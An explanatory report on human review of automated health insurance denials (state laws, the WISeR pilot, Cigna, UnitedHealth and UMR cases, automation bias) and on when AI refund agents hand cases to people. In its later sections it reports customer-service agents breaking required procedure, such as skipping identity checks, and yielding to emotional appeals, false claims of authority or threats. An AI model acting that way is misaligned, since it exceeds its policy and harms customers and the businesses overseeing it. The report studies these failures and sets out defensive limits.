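The Indiana General Assembly's *House Enrolled Act No. 1271* (2026), which took effect in July 2026, bars insurers from using an automated tool as the sole basis for downcoding a claim on medical necessity unless someone reviews the patient's medical record. Both RISE and Silverboard and colleagues describe that reviewer as a health care professional, but the act requires only "an employee or contractor of the insurer". Because the rule mentions medical necessity, it may not apply to a dispute about the complexity of a visit. The act also bars providers from submitting a claim prepared by an automated tool unless a person has reviewed it.

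Illinois has chosen a broader rule, starting in January 2028. The Illinois General Assembly's *Transparency in Downcoding Act* allows software to identify claims that might justify a lower code, but requires a "natural person" to make or review every downcoding decision. That person must follow the American Medical Association's coding guidelines and consider the information on the claim, but doesn't have to be a clinician or look at the patient's chart at this stage. If the doctor disputes the result, a second person with experience of providing the service must examine the medical records. A stricter bill in the General Assembly would have banned automated downcoding and left the decisions to physicians.

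Indiana and Illinois both prohibit downcoding based solely on the diagnosis code. They also require insurers to explain the change and offer a way to contest it. Providers have at least 180 days to appeal in Indiana and at least 90 in Illinois. A medical practice may still decide that a small reduction isn't worth an appeal, though Indiana reduces the work by letting providers contest similar claims in batches.

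### Medicare Advantage and Medicaid

State insurance laws generally don't apply to Medicare Advantage, which has its own federal rules. Since January 2024, its insurers have had to base medical necessity decisions on "the circumstances of each specific individual", as the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026) quotes the rule. A physician or another professional with relevant expertise must review denials. If an algorithm predicts that patients with a broken hip typically leave a nursing home after 16 days, for example, the insurer can't end a patient's coverage on day 16 based on that prediction alone.

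CMS proposed further safeguards on AI in November 2024 but left them out of the final rule in April 2025. Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of prior authorization requests in 2025, compared with 14% in privately managed Medicaid plans and 18% in plans sold on the public insurance marketplaces, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Where prior authorization stands* (2026). These rates alone can't show whether review by clinicians prevented wrong denials.

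Federal Medicaid rules are less specific about software. KFF reports that they require "an individual" with appropriate expertise to make any managed care plan's decision to deny a service, but don't address AI. States can add requirements through their contracts with the plans. Washington's legislature left these plans out of its 2026 law but said it intends to include them as soon as feasible. Indiana's downcoding law also excludes Medicaid, while the Illinois law covers it.

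### The WISeR pilot

The AI trial in traditional Medicare is called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model, or WISeR. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Medicare Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model* (2025) calls it one of the largest expansions of prior authorization in the program's history. The trial is due to run through 2031 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, with one technology company handling the requests in each state. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (2026) reports that a human clinician must review every denial.

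According to CMS's *WISeR Payment Methodology*, a contractor can earn a payment when it refuses a request that doesn't meet Medicare's criteria, provided nobody overturns the refusal on resubmission or appeal. The payment depends partly on what Medicare usually spends on the service in that region. Losing the payment after a successful appeal gives the contractor a reason to avoid wrong refusals, but this reason is weak if few patients appeal.

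Early figures from Texas suggest that the review duty matters. About 62% of requests received initial approval, and the share rose to 84% after physicians reviewed the rest, according to Washington Post reporting cited in Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*. Physician review reversed more than half of the initial refusals. Some doctors may have sent more documents before the review, so the software wasn't necessarily wrong each time. The figures also don't show how many of the remaining refusals were justified.

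Records published by EFF, a digital rights group, show that Innovaccer, the pilot's contractor in Ohio, told CMS it would approve every request automatically until its system was fully working. This protected patients from wrongful refusals, but it also prevented the pilot from reducing waste in Ohio during that time.

Other contractors struggled too. According to Hanson, CMS wrote to four of the six between January and March about backlogs, missing paperwork and patterns of denials that it questioned. EFF had sued the government for records of the pilot, and its article *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) covers about 1,000 pages of them. It describes widespread delays and denials, and reports of harm to patients. Such records are good evidence that serious problems occurred, but complaints alone can't establish how often.

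Better figures may come from CMS. In a June 2026 letter, Rep. DelBene's office (2026) asked the agency for the numbers of requests approved, refused and dismissed in each state, along with waiting times and appeal rates. The pilot counts dismissals separately from refusals, so the clinician's review may not apply to them.

Congress has not stopped Medicare's AI prior authorization pilot. A House committee took a step toward blocking it in June (Olsen, 2026, *House committee takes step toward blocking Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*), but in July the Senate voted along party lines to defeat an attempt to end it (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*).

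### Why state law may not reach an employer's plan

Many large employers pay their workers' medical claims from their own funds and hire an insurer only to process them. These self-funded plans come under the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), a federal law on private employers' benefit plans that overrides state laws relating to those plans. ERISA exempts state insurance laws from this override, but a state may not treat a self-funded plan as an insurer in order to apply those laws to it.

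Two neighbors in Seattle could carry cards from the same insurer and have different rights. If one neighbor's employer bought an insurance policy, Washington's law would require a licensed professional to make any denial based on medical necessity. If the other's employer funds its own plan, the state law probably wouldn't apply, even if the same software handled both requests. KFF notes that most workers with coverage through an employer are in self-funded plans, so this gap affects a large share of the people these laws appear to protect.

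ERISA requires a "full and fair" review of claims, but the Department of Labor hasn't explained what that means when AI is involved. Its case against an administrator accused of denying claims in bulk suggests that it expects an individual assessment, but the case settled without a ruling on that question. Employers must also act in their workers' interest and monitor the companies they hire, though KFF reports that workers have so far failed to enforce this duty in court over health plans. Patients in self-funded plans still have the right to an independent appeal.

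States have more freedom over the coverage they provide to their own employees. Washington applies its new rules to its public employee plans. In September 2026, Connecticut announced AI rules for its state employee plans, and its comptroller wants legislators to apply similar rules to all state-regulated plans (Golvala, 2026, *CT announces AI regulations for state employee health plans*).

Insurers' own promises could fill part of the gap. In 2025, many insurers pledged that medical professionals would review prior authorization denials involving clinical issues. An insurer could also apply the pledge to the self-funded plans it administers. But the pledge is voluntary and doesn't cover purely administrative denials.

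The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which represents state regulators, also adopted a model bulletin on AI in 2023, and at least 25 states had issued guidance based on it by April 2026. The bulletin covers every type of state-regulated insurance. Under it, insurers should follow existing law, adopt written controls on AI and expect questions from regulators about their systems and outside suppliers. The American Medical Association points out that such bulletins are not enforceable as law. An insurer could meet the bulletin's expectations without having a physician review each denial, unless another law required it.

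### The European approach

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which isn't specific to health insurance, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law or based on the person's explicit consent. For decisions based on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention and contest the result. The first human review may therefore come after a refusal, and Article 22 doesn't require the reviewer to be a clinician. Decisions that use health data face tighter conditions.

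Its word "solely" raises the same problem as "sole basis" in the American laws. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice addressed this problem in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a loan to someone with a poor SCHUFA score, and the agency argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

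The European test looks at how much influence a score has in practice, so a company that scores medical necessity for an insurer could be making the decision itself if the insurer's reviewers almost always follow the score. A reviewer's signature might be enough to satisfy an American law that forbids only sole reliance on AI. The score's influence is harder to fake than a signature, but it is also harder to measure.

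### Speed and consistency against individual judgment

Insurers argue that automation makes decisions faster, cheaper and more consistent. The Kansas Legislative Research Department cites a review by Medicaid's advisory commission, which notes studies suggesting that prior authorization can lower costs without harming the quality of care. CMS defends WISeR on similar grounds in the Federal Register (2025), saying that earlier prior authorization programs significantly reduced spending on the services they targeted. When a group of state insurance legislators considered a model law on AI in claims, industry representatives called it premature.

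Speed and cost are mostly arguments for automatic approvals, which these laws generally allow. Requiring review only of denials costs less than requiring it for every decision. If a physician's review cost $20 (an invented figure), reviewing all 3.2 million full or partial denials in Medicare Advantage in 2023 would have cost the industry $64 million.

A stronger argument against human review is that two physicians may decide the same request differently, while a fixed rule would not. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1120* (2024) accepts that AI can be far more accurate and reliable than people, but warns that biased data can make it consistently unfair and that its reasoning may be impossible to inspect.

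Physicians emphasize the needs of the individual patient. In a 2024 American Medical Association survey, 61% of physicians said they were concerned that insurers' use of AI was increasing denials. The association represents doctors, who also have a financial interest in fewer denials, and the survey measured concern, not the effect of AI. Sen. Becker's office published an argument for California's bill that an algorithm doesn't have complete information about a patient's medical history and needs.

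This argument has become weaker as AI has improved. A current language model can read an entire chart, possibly more thoroughly than a physician with seven minutes to do it. The insurer's physician has usually never met the patient either. Accountability may be a better argument for human review. The Washington law's sponsor said that only physicians should deny care because they have taken an oath to do no harm (Washington Senate Democrats, *Orwall bill to improve prior authorization transparency signed into law*, 2026). The treating doctor can also question a named physician, and that physician can lose their license. This accountability requires the physician to actually make the decision, and a signature is weak evidence that they did.

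### Could federal law override the state rules?

As of December 2026, federal preemption of these state laws appears to remain a proposal. Republicans in Congress tried and failed in 2025 to ban state regulation of AI for ten years. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In its 2026 policy framework, his administration asked Congress to override "cumbersome" state AI laws but preserve general state laws that protect consumers and prevent fraud. An executive order can't repeal a state statute by itself, so the federal government would need a court ruling or an act of Congress.

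States have kept legislating in the meantime. The laws in Colorado, Georgia and Utah take effect on January 1, 2027, as does Iowa's rule on qualified reviewers. National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026) reported in July that bills had died in New Hampshire and Louisiana and were still pending in Pennsylvania and Oklahoma.

If Congress bans state AI rules, whether a state law stays in force may depend on its wording. The ban would most directly threaten provisions that single out AI, such as California's limits on software tools. Arizona's law would probably be safer because it regulates how a medical director reviews a denial and does not mention AI.

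## Do human reviewers catch wrong denials?

Human reviewers catch some wrong denials and miss many others. How many they catch depends largely on whether their review can change the outcome. A review can't prevent a wrong denial if the denial would go out whatever the patient's file contains.

### What a real review needs

A reviewer can change the outcome only if she has enough time to read the case, access to the patient's file, the medical knowledge to judge it, and the authority to overrule the software without being penalized. Even a specialist with the full chart and half an hour to read it will tend to agree with the software if disagreeing lowers her bonus.

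An insurer can look for ineffective review by counting how often each reviewer overturns a proposed denial. In the Texas part of Medicare's WISeR pilot, physicians reversed more than half of the initial refusals, so their review had some effect. If a reviewer overturns none of 5,000 proposed denials, either the software is nearly perfect or the reviewer isn't really checking its decisions. The insurer can find out which by planting wrong denials among the cases and seeing whether the reviewer catches them.

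Three American legal cases concern reviews that allegedly did not meet these conditions. None has produced a ruling after trial, so most of what follows consists of allegations and responses to them.

### Cigna's PxDx

The insurer Cigna uses a list called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", which shows the diagnoses for which it will pay for each test or procedure. Its system automatically approves a claim if the procedure and diagnosis codes match the list, and sends certain mismatches to a medical director, a doctor employed to review claims.

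In 2023, ProPublica reported, based on internal documents and interviews with former staff, that these doctors signed denials in batches without opening patients' files. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in that time. Even if she had done nothing else for 40 eight-hour days, she would have had less than ten seconds per claim.

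Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which sets out both sides' positions, Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It argues that PxDx speeds up approvals and that its doctors could rely on coverage policies based on medical research. It says they looked at the procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy and other basic information on the claim before agreeing to a denial. Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". Its description of the review doesn't mention the patient's chart, so the dispute is partly about whether checking a claim against a policy is enough.

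The US District Court for the Eastern District of California addressed that dispute in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). When ruling on the motion, the judge had to assume that the patients' allegations were true. The plans promised that a medical director would decide medical necessity, and he held that their plain language conflicted with Cigna's reading, which would have let an algorithm decide as long as a medical director "pushes the button". He also found that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a request could not oversee the algorithm, so the patients had adequately alleged a breach of California's rule on who may deny care. That rule sets no minimum time, but the order suggests that a review can be too short to satisfy it.

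The judge dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits. The remaining claims concern whether patients received the review they were promised, and Cigna could lose them even if many of the denials were correct.

The case is still far from a verdict. One plaintiff withdrew in August 2026, leaving two (*Joint Stipulation*, 2026). Later that month, the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) proposed an October 29 deadline for the plaintiffs' request to represent a wider class, with written arguments continuing until March 2027. The existing schedule put the trial in November 2027. A similar case against Cigna is under way in Connecticut.

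PxDx also changed which claims were worth denying. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna paid many of the cheaper claims. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list. It expected to deny more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. At the old processing cost, those denials would have lost money. The expense of a proper review had therefore protected patients with small claims until batch signatures made denials cheaper.

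### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

The *Lokken* lawsuit raises a different worry, that reviewers may have had little freedom to depart from a software prediction. The software, nH Predict, estimates what care a patient will need after leaving the hospital, such as time in a nursing home. The families of two deceased Medicare Advantage members sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, alleging that it used these estimates in place of doctors' judgment and ended coverage too early. Their complaint also alleges that the company set targets for keeping nursing home stays within 1% of the predicted length and disciplined employees who deviated.

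UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. Its subsidiary Optum describes the software as a guide for telling families and providers what care a patient may need, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. It says that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan, and that qualified physicians decide medical necessity.

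*Refusal of Recovery*, an October 2024 report by the majority staff of the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for prior authorization of care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* notes that the increase followed the introduction of nH Predict in 2019. The timing fits the families' account, but the pandemic and other changes in review policy could also have moved the rate. The higher rate also doesn't show how many of the extra denials were wrong.

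In February 2025, the court dismissed several claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. It let the contract claims continue because UnitedHealth had stated in its coverage documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. As in the Cigna case, the remaining question is whether the insurer delivered the review it had promised. The court hasn't decided whether nH Predict replaced that review. In March 2026, it ordered UnitedHealth to hand over a wide range of internal records.

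The families now also argue that every member overpaid, because the premiums included a claims review that members never got (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion*, 2026). UnitedHealth wanted to raise the "filed-rate" defense, which limits lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator. On September 1, 2026, the judge allowed it to do so and extended the deadline for the families' expert evidence to October 14 (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Minute Entry*, 2026). UnitedHealth Group filed its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) on September 4.

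### UMR's bulk denials

In July 2023, the US Department of Labor sued UMR, a claims administrator also owned by UnitedHealth, over denials affecting at least 2,136 self-funded plans. The department alleged that UMR should have assessed the medical necessity of urine drug tests but "applied no standard and simply denied all the claims", as quoted in the Star Tribune's *UnitedHealth paying $20.25M to settle lawsuit alleging improper denial*.

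The legal standard for emergency room visits is whether a sensible person without medical training would have thought the symptoms were an emergency. The department alleged that UMR instead relied on lists of diagnoses. If someone goes to the hospital with chest pain and turns out to have heartburn, the claim could meet the legal standard but be denied because of the diagnosis. A reviewer would have to read about the symptoms to catch that mistake.

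UMR moved to dismiss the case, and the parties settled before trial. The US District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin's *Consent Order and Judgment* (2025) requires payments of at least $20.25 million, plus a civil penalty, and contains no admission of wrongdoing. Patients receive $68.85 for each affected drug test, or up to $172.12 if they can prove they paid more. UMR also had to reprocess emergency claims for its current clients. It said it no longer uses either disputed policy, and it must give the department 60 days' notice before bringing one back.

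The court entered the order on March 19, 2025, according to the Georgetown Litigation Tracker, so the last individual payments were due in January 2026. The court retains authority only to enforce the order. UMR may charge the compensation to the employers' plans, which would have paid for valid claims had UMR approved them, but it must cover the administrative costs itself. Charging the plans is fair to UMR, which processes other people's money, but it also weakens UMR's incentive to review claims properly.

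### Automation bias

Reviewers can miss wrong denials even when nobody rushes them or punishes disagreement, because people tend to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. This tendency is called automation bias. A reviewer who sees "deny: not medically necessary" at the top of a file may read the rest looking for support, or stop reading once the recommendation seems plausible.

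Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of incorrect AI advice on physicians' diagnoses in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They randomly divided 44 physicians in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in using AI, into two groups. Each physician diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. One group received advice without errors, while the other received advice with errors inserted in three of the six cases. The first group scored 84.9% and the second 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, so the training evidently didn't make the physicians immune to errors in the advice.

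Experience helps reviewers catch errors, but even experienced reviewers can miss more than half of them. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 45%. These results would put r, the catch rate in the break-even formula, between 0.2 and 0.45.

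The doctors in these experiments were making diagnoses, and controlled experiments on insurers' doctors reviewing denials seem to be lacking. The effect in claims review could be smaller, because a reviewer can compare the case with a written policy. It could also be larger, because software that is right 98% of the time gives a reviewer little reason to stay alert, whereas the doctors in the experiments saw many errors. Current language models can also write a fluent justification for a wrong denial, which probably makes the error harder to notice.

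### What appeals can and cannot measure

Appeals seem to measure wrong denials directly. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) counts 4.1 million full or partial denials in 2024. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of them, and insurers fully or partly reversed about 81% of the denials they reconsidered.

People don't appeal denials at random, so we can't conclude that 81% of all denials were wrong. A doctor is more likely to appeal when the treatment is important, the records are strong and the insurer has made an obvious mistake. The same problem affects the *Lokken* plaintiffs' allegation that nH Predict has "a 90% error rate", a phrase quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*, because their complaint bases the figure on denials that patients appealed.

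These figures set only very wide limits on the share of denials that were wrong. If insurers reversed 81% of the 11.5% of denials that were appealed, they reversed about 9% of all denials. Nobody reconsidered the 88.5% that were not appealed. Even if every appeal reached the right result, the share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 9%, if all the unappealed denials were correct, to 98%, if none were.

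A reversal doesn't always mean that the first reviewer made a mistake. The doctor may have later sent a scan or treatment history that was missing from the original request. In that case the patient should have had the treatment all along, but the first reviewer could not have known that. An upheld denial may also be wrong.

A random sample of denials avoids the selection bias in appeal statistics. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), a report by the Office of Inspector General at the Department of Health and Human Services, describes an expert review of 250 randomly sampled prior authorization denials that 15 large insurers issued during one week in June 2019. It estimates that 13% of such denials met Medicare's coverage rules, so the insurers should probably have approved them. In a separate sample of refused payments, the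 share was 18%, and the most common causes included people overlooking documents during manual review. The data are old, and insurers now use far more AI, but this is still much better evidence on the overall error rate than any appeal statistic.

A 13% error rate and an 81% reversal rate can both be true. Suppose 130 of 1,000 denials are wrong, and patients appeal 115 of the 1,000, mostly wrong ones. They could win 93 of those appeals (81%), which would leave 37 wrong denials uncorrected.

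Comparing reversal rates is also of little use because appeal rates vary so much between types of coverage. ProPublica reported in 2023 that members of Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans appealed about one in five prior authorization denials and won about 80% of the time. For PxDx denials, Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal. Patients often pay a small bill, such as $200 for a blood test, rather than appeal. In 2021 federal data covering more than 49 million denials, people appealed about 0.2%, according to PBS News Hour.

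A high reversal rate is still a useful warning about a particular rule. According to the Labor Department's complaint, UMR found that appeals overturned 98% of its denials of drug tests from emergency rooms, and it changed the policy in 2018, as BenefitsPRO (2023) reports. The denials had begun in 2015. An insurer that tracked reversals by rule every month could have noticed the problem much sooner and then reopened the denials that nobody had appealed.

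### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

The remedy with the most direct experimental support is to have reviewers record their own judgment before seeing the software's. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists who read X-rays with help from AI. Those who had to give a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI afterward, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI.

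For denials, that trade-off is often acceptable, because wrongly refusing care can do more harm than wrongly paying for it. An insurer could require independent judgments for expensive or urgent treatment and for a random share of other cases. The random share would also let the insurer measure how often its reviewers and software disagree, which it can't do reliably if reviewers have already seen the software's decision.

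A second reviewer helps only if that person reviews the case independently. Suppose each of two reviewers misses half of the wrong denials. If their mistakes are unrelated, a quarter of the wrong denials get past both, but if the second reviewer simply trusts the first, half do. The Texas figures and the many successful appeals suggest that a second look often changes the result, although some of those changes are due to new documents.

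In one of the PxDx denials, Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed a man's vitamin D deficiency. On appeal, a different Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the records showed no earlier deficiency, although finding one would have required a test. An outside doctor then read the file and found the test medically necessary, seven months after the patient had it. This is only one case, but it supports sending at least some denials to a reviewer whose employer doesn't gain from them.

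The doctor's written reason for that refusal was specific to the patient and still wrong. Writing it down didn't prevent the error, but it gave the patient something to contest, whereas the first letter had said only that the test wasn't "medically necessary".

Having to justify a decision may also make people more careful. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students in a simulated flight task made fewer errors from relying too much on automation when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. The study supports holding reviewers accountable more than it supports requiring written reasons. Written reasons have also lost much of their value since then, because a language model can now produce a convincing, case-specific one in seconds. They are better evidence of a review if the reviewer writes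 them before seeing the software's draft and cites the page of the chart that settled the question.

Workload limits have the weakest direct evidence, since their support comes from Bartolucci and Vivo's queueing model rather than a trial in a claims department. Limits can't make reviewers disagree with the software, but they are still necessary because reviewers need more than 1.2 seconds to read a chart.

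Such a limit would be expensive at the scale of PxDx. Reviewing 300,000 denials at seven minutes each would take 35,000 hours, the work of about 109 full-time doctors for two months. PxDx's creator told ProPublica that reviewing every denial by hand would mean hiring many more medical directors. The insurer could hire fewer if it went back to paying the small claims that cost more to review than to pay.

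## When should an AI agent hand a refund to a person?

As with insurance claims, many refunds cost less than a careful review, so an AI agent can reasonably pay most of these on its own. It should hand the case to a person when the request exceeds a spending limit or conflicts with the order records, when the customer disputes a refusal, or when the conversation is starting to go wrong. The payment system can enforce the spending limits, but it is harder to recognize a failing conversation in time.

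### Limits outside the model

An agent acts on what customers type, so a persuasive customer can influence what it tries to do. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) checks for refunds larger than the customer's payment, account access given on the basis of a name alone, and cancellations the customer never requested. It also checks whether agents break policy in response to an emotional appeal, a false claim of authority or a threat to complain.

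Ordinary code can prevent several of these failures. The agent submits an order number, an item and a reason, and the payment system checks its own records to confirm that the signed-in customer placed and paid for the order and that the return period is still open. It rejects any amount greater than the original payment minus earlier refunds. It sends money only to the original card or account, so nothing a customer writes can redirect the refund.

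No database shows whether a mug arrived broken, and a customer can forge a photo of the damage, so the shop needs to limit what the agent may pay on such requests without a person's approval. The shop can set the limit on a single refund from the cost of a review and the cost of an error, as with any other escalation threshold, but that limit does little to stop repeated requests. The table shows how much dishonest customers could collect in one day as the shop adds limits. The figures are invented, and the last row assumes no other refunds that day.

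| Limits in force | One customer makes 40 requests for $95 | 100 accounts each make two requests for $95 |
|---|---|---|
| $100 per refund | $3,800 | $19,000 |
| Also $200 per customer in 30 days | $190 | $19,000 |
| Also $5,000 a day for all automatic refunds | $190 | $4,940 |

The customer limit doesn't help against the 100 accounts because each one stays below $200. Counting refunds by payment card and delivery address, as well as by account, would make this splitting harder. The daily limit also caps the losses from the agent's mistakes. If the agent misreads a new returns policy and starts paying everyone $95, it can lose at most $5,000 before a person has to review the refunds.

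Once a total reaches its limit, the system should send further requests to a person instead of refusing them, since most customers affected by a daily limit will be honest. It also has to add each refund to the totals before paying it. Otherwise, two requests that arrive in the same second could both use the last $95 of a customer's allowance.

For a refund above the limit, the agent can still collect the evidence and prepare the payment. The person's approval should cover one order and one exact amount, and the agent should need a new approval if it changes either. The person should also see the original conversation, because the agent's summary may repeat the misunderstanding that caused the problem.

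### How reliable are the agents?

Limits cap the cost of mistakes, but the number of mistakes depends on the agent. The best-known tests of customer-service agents are the τ-bench (tau-bench) family. A simulated customer makes a request, and the agent must follow a written policy while using tools to look up and change records. Some tasks in τ²-bench, the second version, require the agent to refuse, and others require it to act (*PolicyGuide*, 2026). The agent passes a task if the database ends up in the right state and the conversation meets the task's other requirements.

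Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on the retail tasks in May 2026, at 91.9%, and the average of 23 models was 75.2%, according to LLM Stats' *Tau2 Retail*. Newer models have come out since, so the current best is probably higher. Small differences between scores mean little because developers use different prompts and tool descriptions, according to Steel.dev's *τ-bench leaderboard*.

Scores on the original airline tasks are now mainly of historical interest. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps 26 of the 50 tasks because the others had faults. Some answer keys contradicted the policy. For example, some required the agent to cancel flights that the policy didn't allow it to cancel, so an agent that correctly refused would have failed.

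Agents do much worse when the rules are hard to find. *τ-Knowledge* (2026) describes a banking test in which the policies and product details are spread over 698 documents. The best agent succeeded on roughly 37% of tasks at the first attempt, based on figures from Sierra, the company behind the benchmark. This test is a closer match for a bank or an insurer than for a shop with a two-page returns policy, which is more like the retail test.

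An agent can also reach the right result in the wrong way. *CXBench* (October 2026) tested seven language models on 120 customer-service tasks in regulated fields such as banking, insurance and healthcare. The models reached the right outcome in 69% of 840 runs, but they did so while following the required process in only 14% of all runs. About four in five of the successful runs therefore broke procedure.

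These breaches matter even when the refund is correct. An agent that skips the identity check will still pay the right person as long as the customer is honest, so a test of outcomes alone won't reveal the weakness until someone exploits it. A shop can stop the agent from skipping the identity check or the customer's confirmation by making the refund tool unavailable until the shop's software has recorded both.

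Consistency is another problem. τ-bench measures it with pass^k, which counts a task as solved only if the agent succeeds in all k attempts. An agent with a 92% chance of success on each independent attempt has only about a 51% chance of succeeding eight times in a row. Sierra found that some models with lower overall scores were much more consistent across repeated trials. A shop may prefer such a model because the shop can write an escalation rule for requests the agent always gets wrong, but not for random failures.

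### The Alibaba experiment

Benchmarks use simulated customers. The most detailed evidence on real customers comes from Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese online marketplace. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, May 2026) analyzes 680,676 chats handled by 647 customer service workers in August 2024.

For the first two weeks of August, people handled every chat. From August 15 to 31, an AI agent handled certain standardized requests for 302 randomly assigned workers, who supervised it and handled all their other chats themselves. The remaining 345 workers, the control group, worked without the agent. Requests suitable for the AI made up only 5.8% of all chats.

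The agent made these chats about 15% shorter on average, but customers rated them 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale. Customers were not clearly more likely to contact Taobao again about the same problem within seven days, though a secondary analysis by the hour showed a small increase. Across all chats, including those without the AI, average duration fell by about 3%, with no clear change in ratings or repeat contacts.

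People took over from the agent in 65% of the chats it started. Software triggered a technical escalation when a request went beyond the agent's abilities, and an emotional escalation when it detected frustration or doubt. Workers could also step in on their own judgment. The next table compares each outcome with similar chats that control workers handled from start to finish.

| What happened | Share of the agent's chats | Duration | Repeat contacts | Rating |
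|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent finished alone | 35.0% | 48% shorter | No clear change | 0.86 lower |
| Technical escalation | 44.1% | 21% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
| Emotional escalation | 8.6% | 50% longer | 6 points higher | 0.93 lower |
| Worker stepped in | 12.3% | 10% longer | 3 points lower (weak evidence) | 0.52 lower |

The durations differ from those in the paper's text, which reports changes in the logarithm of duration as percentage changes. For chats the agent finished alone, the text reports a 64.6% reduction, but the coefficient corresponds to 48%.

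Wang and colleagues randomly assigned the workers, so their evidence for the overall effects is strong. The comparisons between types of escalation are weaker evidence because the researchers could not randomly assign which customers became angry. Instead, they matched each of the agent's chats with a human-handled one on characteristics such as the type of problem, the worker's past performance, and the mood and urgency of the customer's first message.

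Matching can't remove one important bias. The emotional escalations include only chats that went badly, while the matched human chats include many that started the same way and went well. Some of the frustrated customers would probably have become frustrated with a person too, so the figures may overstate the harm done by the AI. For chats that the agent finished alone, the bias favors the AI, which makes their low ratings more surprising. Wang and colleagues suggest that these customers disliked the agent's style of communication, since they didn't come back more often with the same problem.

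Only 17% of chats received a rating, and the comparison for emotional escalations uses just 446 ratings. The AI system is also more than two years old. A current agent would probably need technical help less often, but it is less clear that customers have become more willing to deal with one.

### Handing over before the customer is angry

The software usually triggered emotional escalations late in the chat, after frustration had built up. Technical escalations and those started by workers came much earlier. After an emotional escalation, workers sent an average of 8.9 messages, compared with about 10 after the other types. A language model that assessed the transcripts classified workers as taking the initiative in 44% of chats with emotional escalations and about 57% of the others.

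Lauren Xiaoyuan Lu, one of the researchers, says in Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle* that workers make less effort because they know how hard it is to win back an angry customer. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't prove it. Workers who join a chat near its end may have less left to say. They may also have chosen to step into chats that looked easier to save, which would make early intervention seem more effective than it is.

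A shop still has good reason to escalate before a customer gets angry. Earlier signs include a customer asking the same question twice, disputing a figure in the records or asking for a person. In one example chat in the paper, a customer had paid 653 yuan but was refunded only 598. The agent replied that the refund had gone through and that there was no issue. After the customer objected, a worker found that the refund request had left out a service fee and arranged to return the rest. A rule that compared the two amounts could have escalated the chat as soon as the customer mentioned them.

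Earlier handovers take up more of the workers' time, and some of the chats would have ended well without a handover. A shop could measure the benefit by randomly choosing which customers to transfer at the first sign of trouble and which at the usual point. The Alibaba experiment didn't vary the timing in this way.

The worker should receive the transcript, the order records, the actions the agent has already taken and the reason for the escalation. An early handover helps customers much less if they have to explain everything again. The agent should lose access to the refund tool once the worker takes over, so that they can't both act on the same request.

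### Specialists or mixed roles?

A company can have some workers only supervise AI chats, or have everyone combine supervision with ordinary chats. Dedicated supervisors would probably notice trouble sooner because they would have nothing else to watch. But they would spend their days with customers the AI had already frustrated, and they could become less familiar with ordinary cases. Lu recommends extra training, incentives and recognition for anyone in that role.

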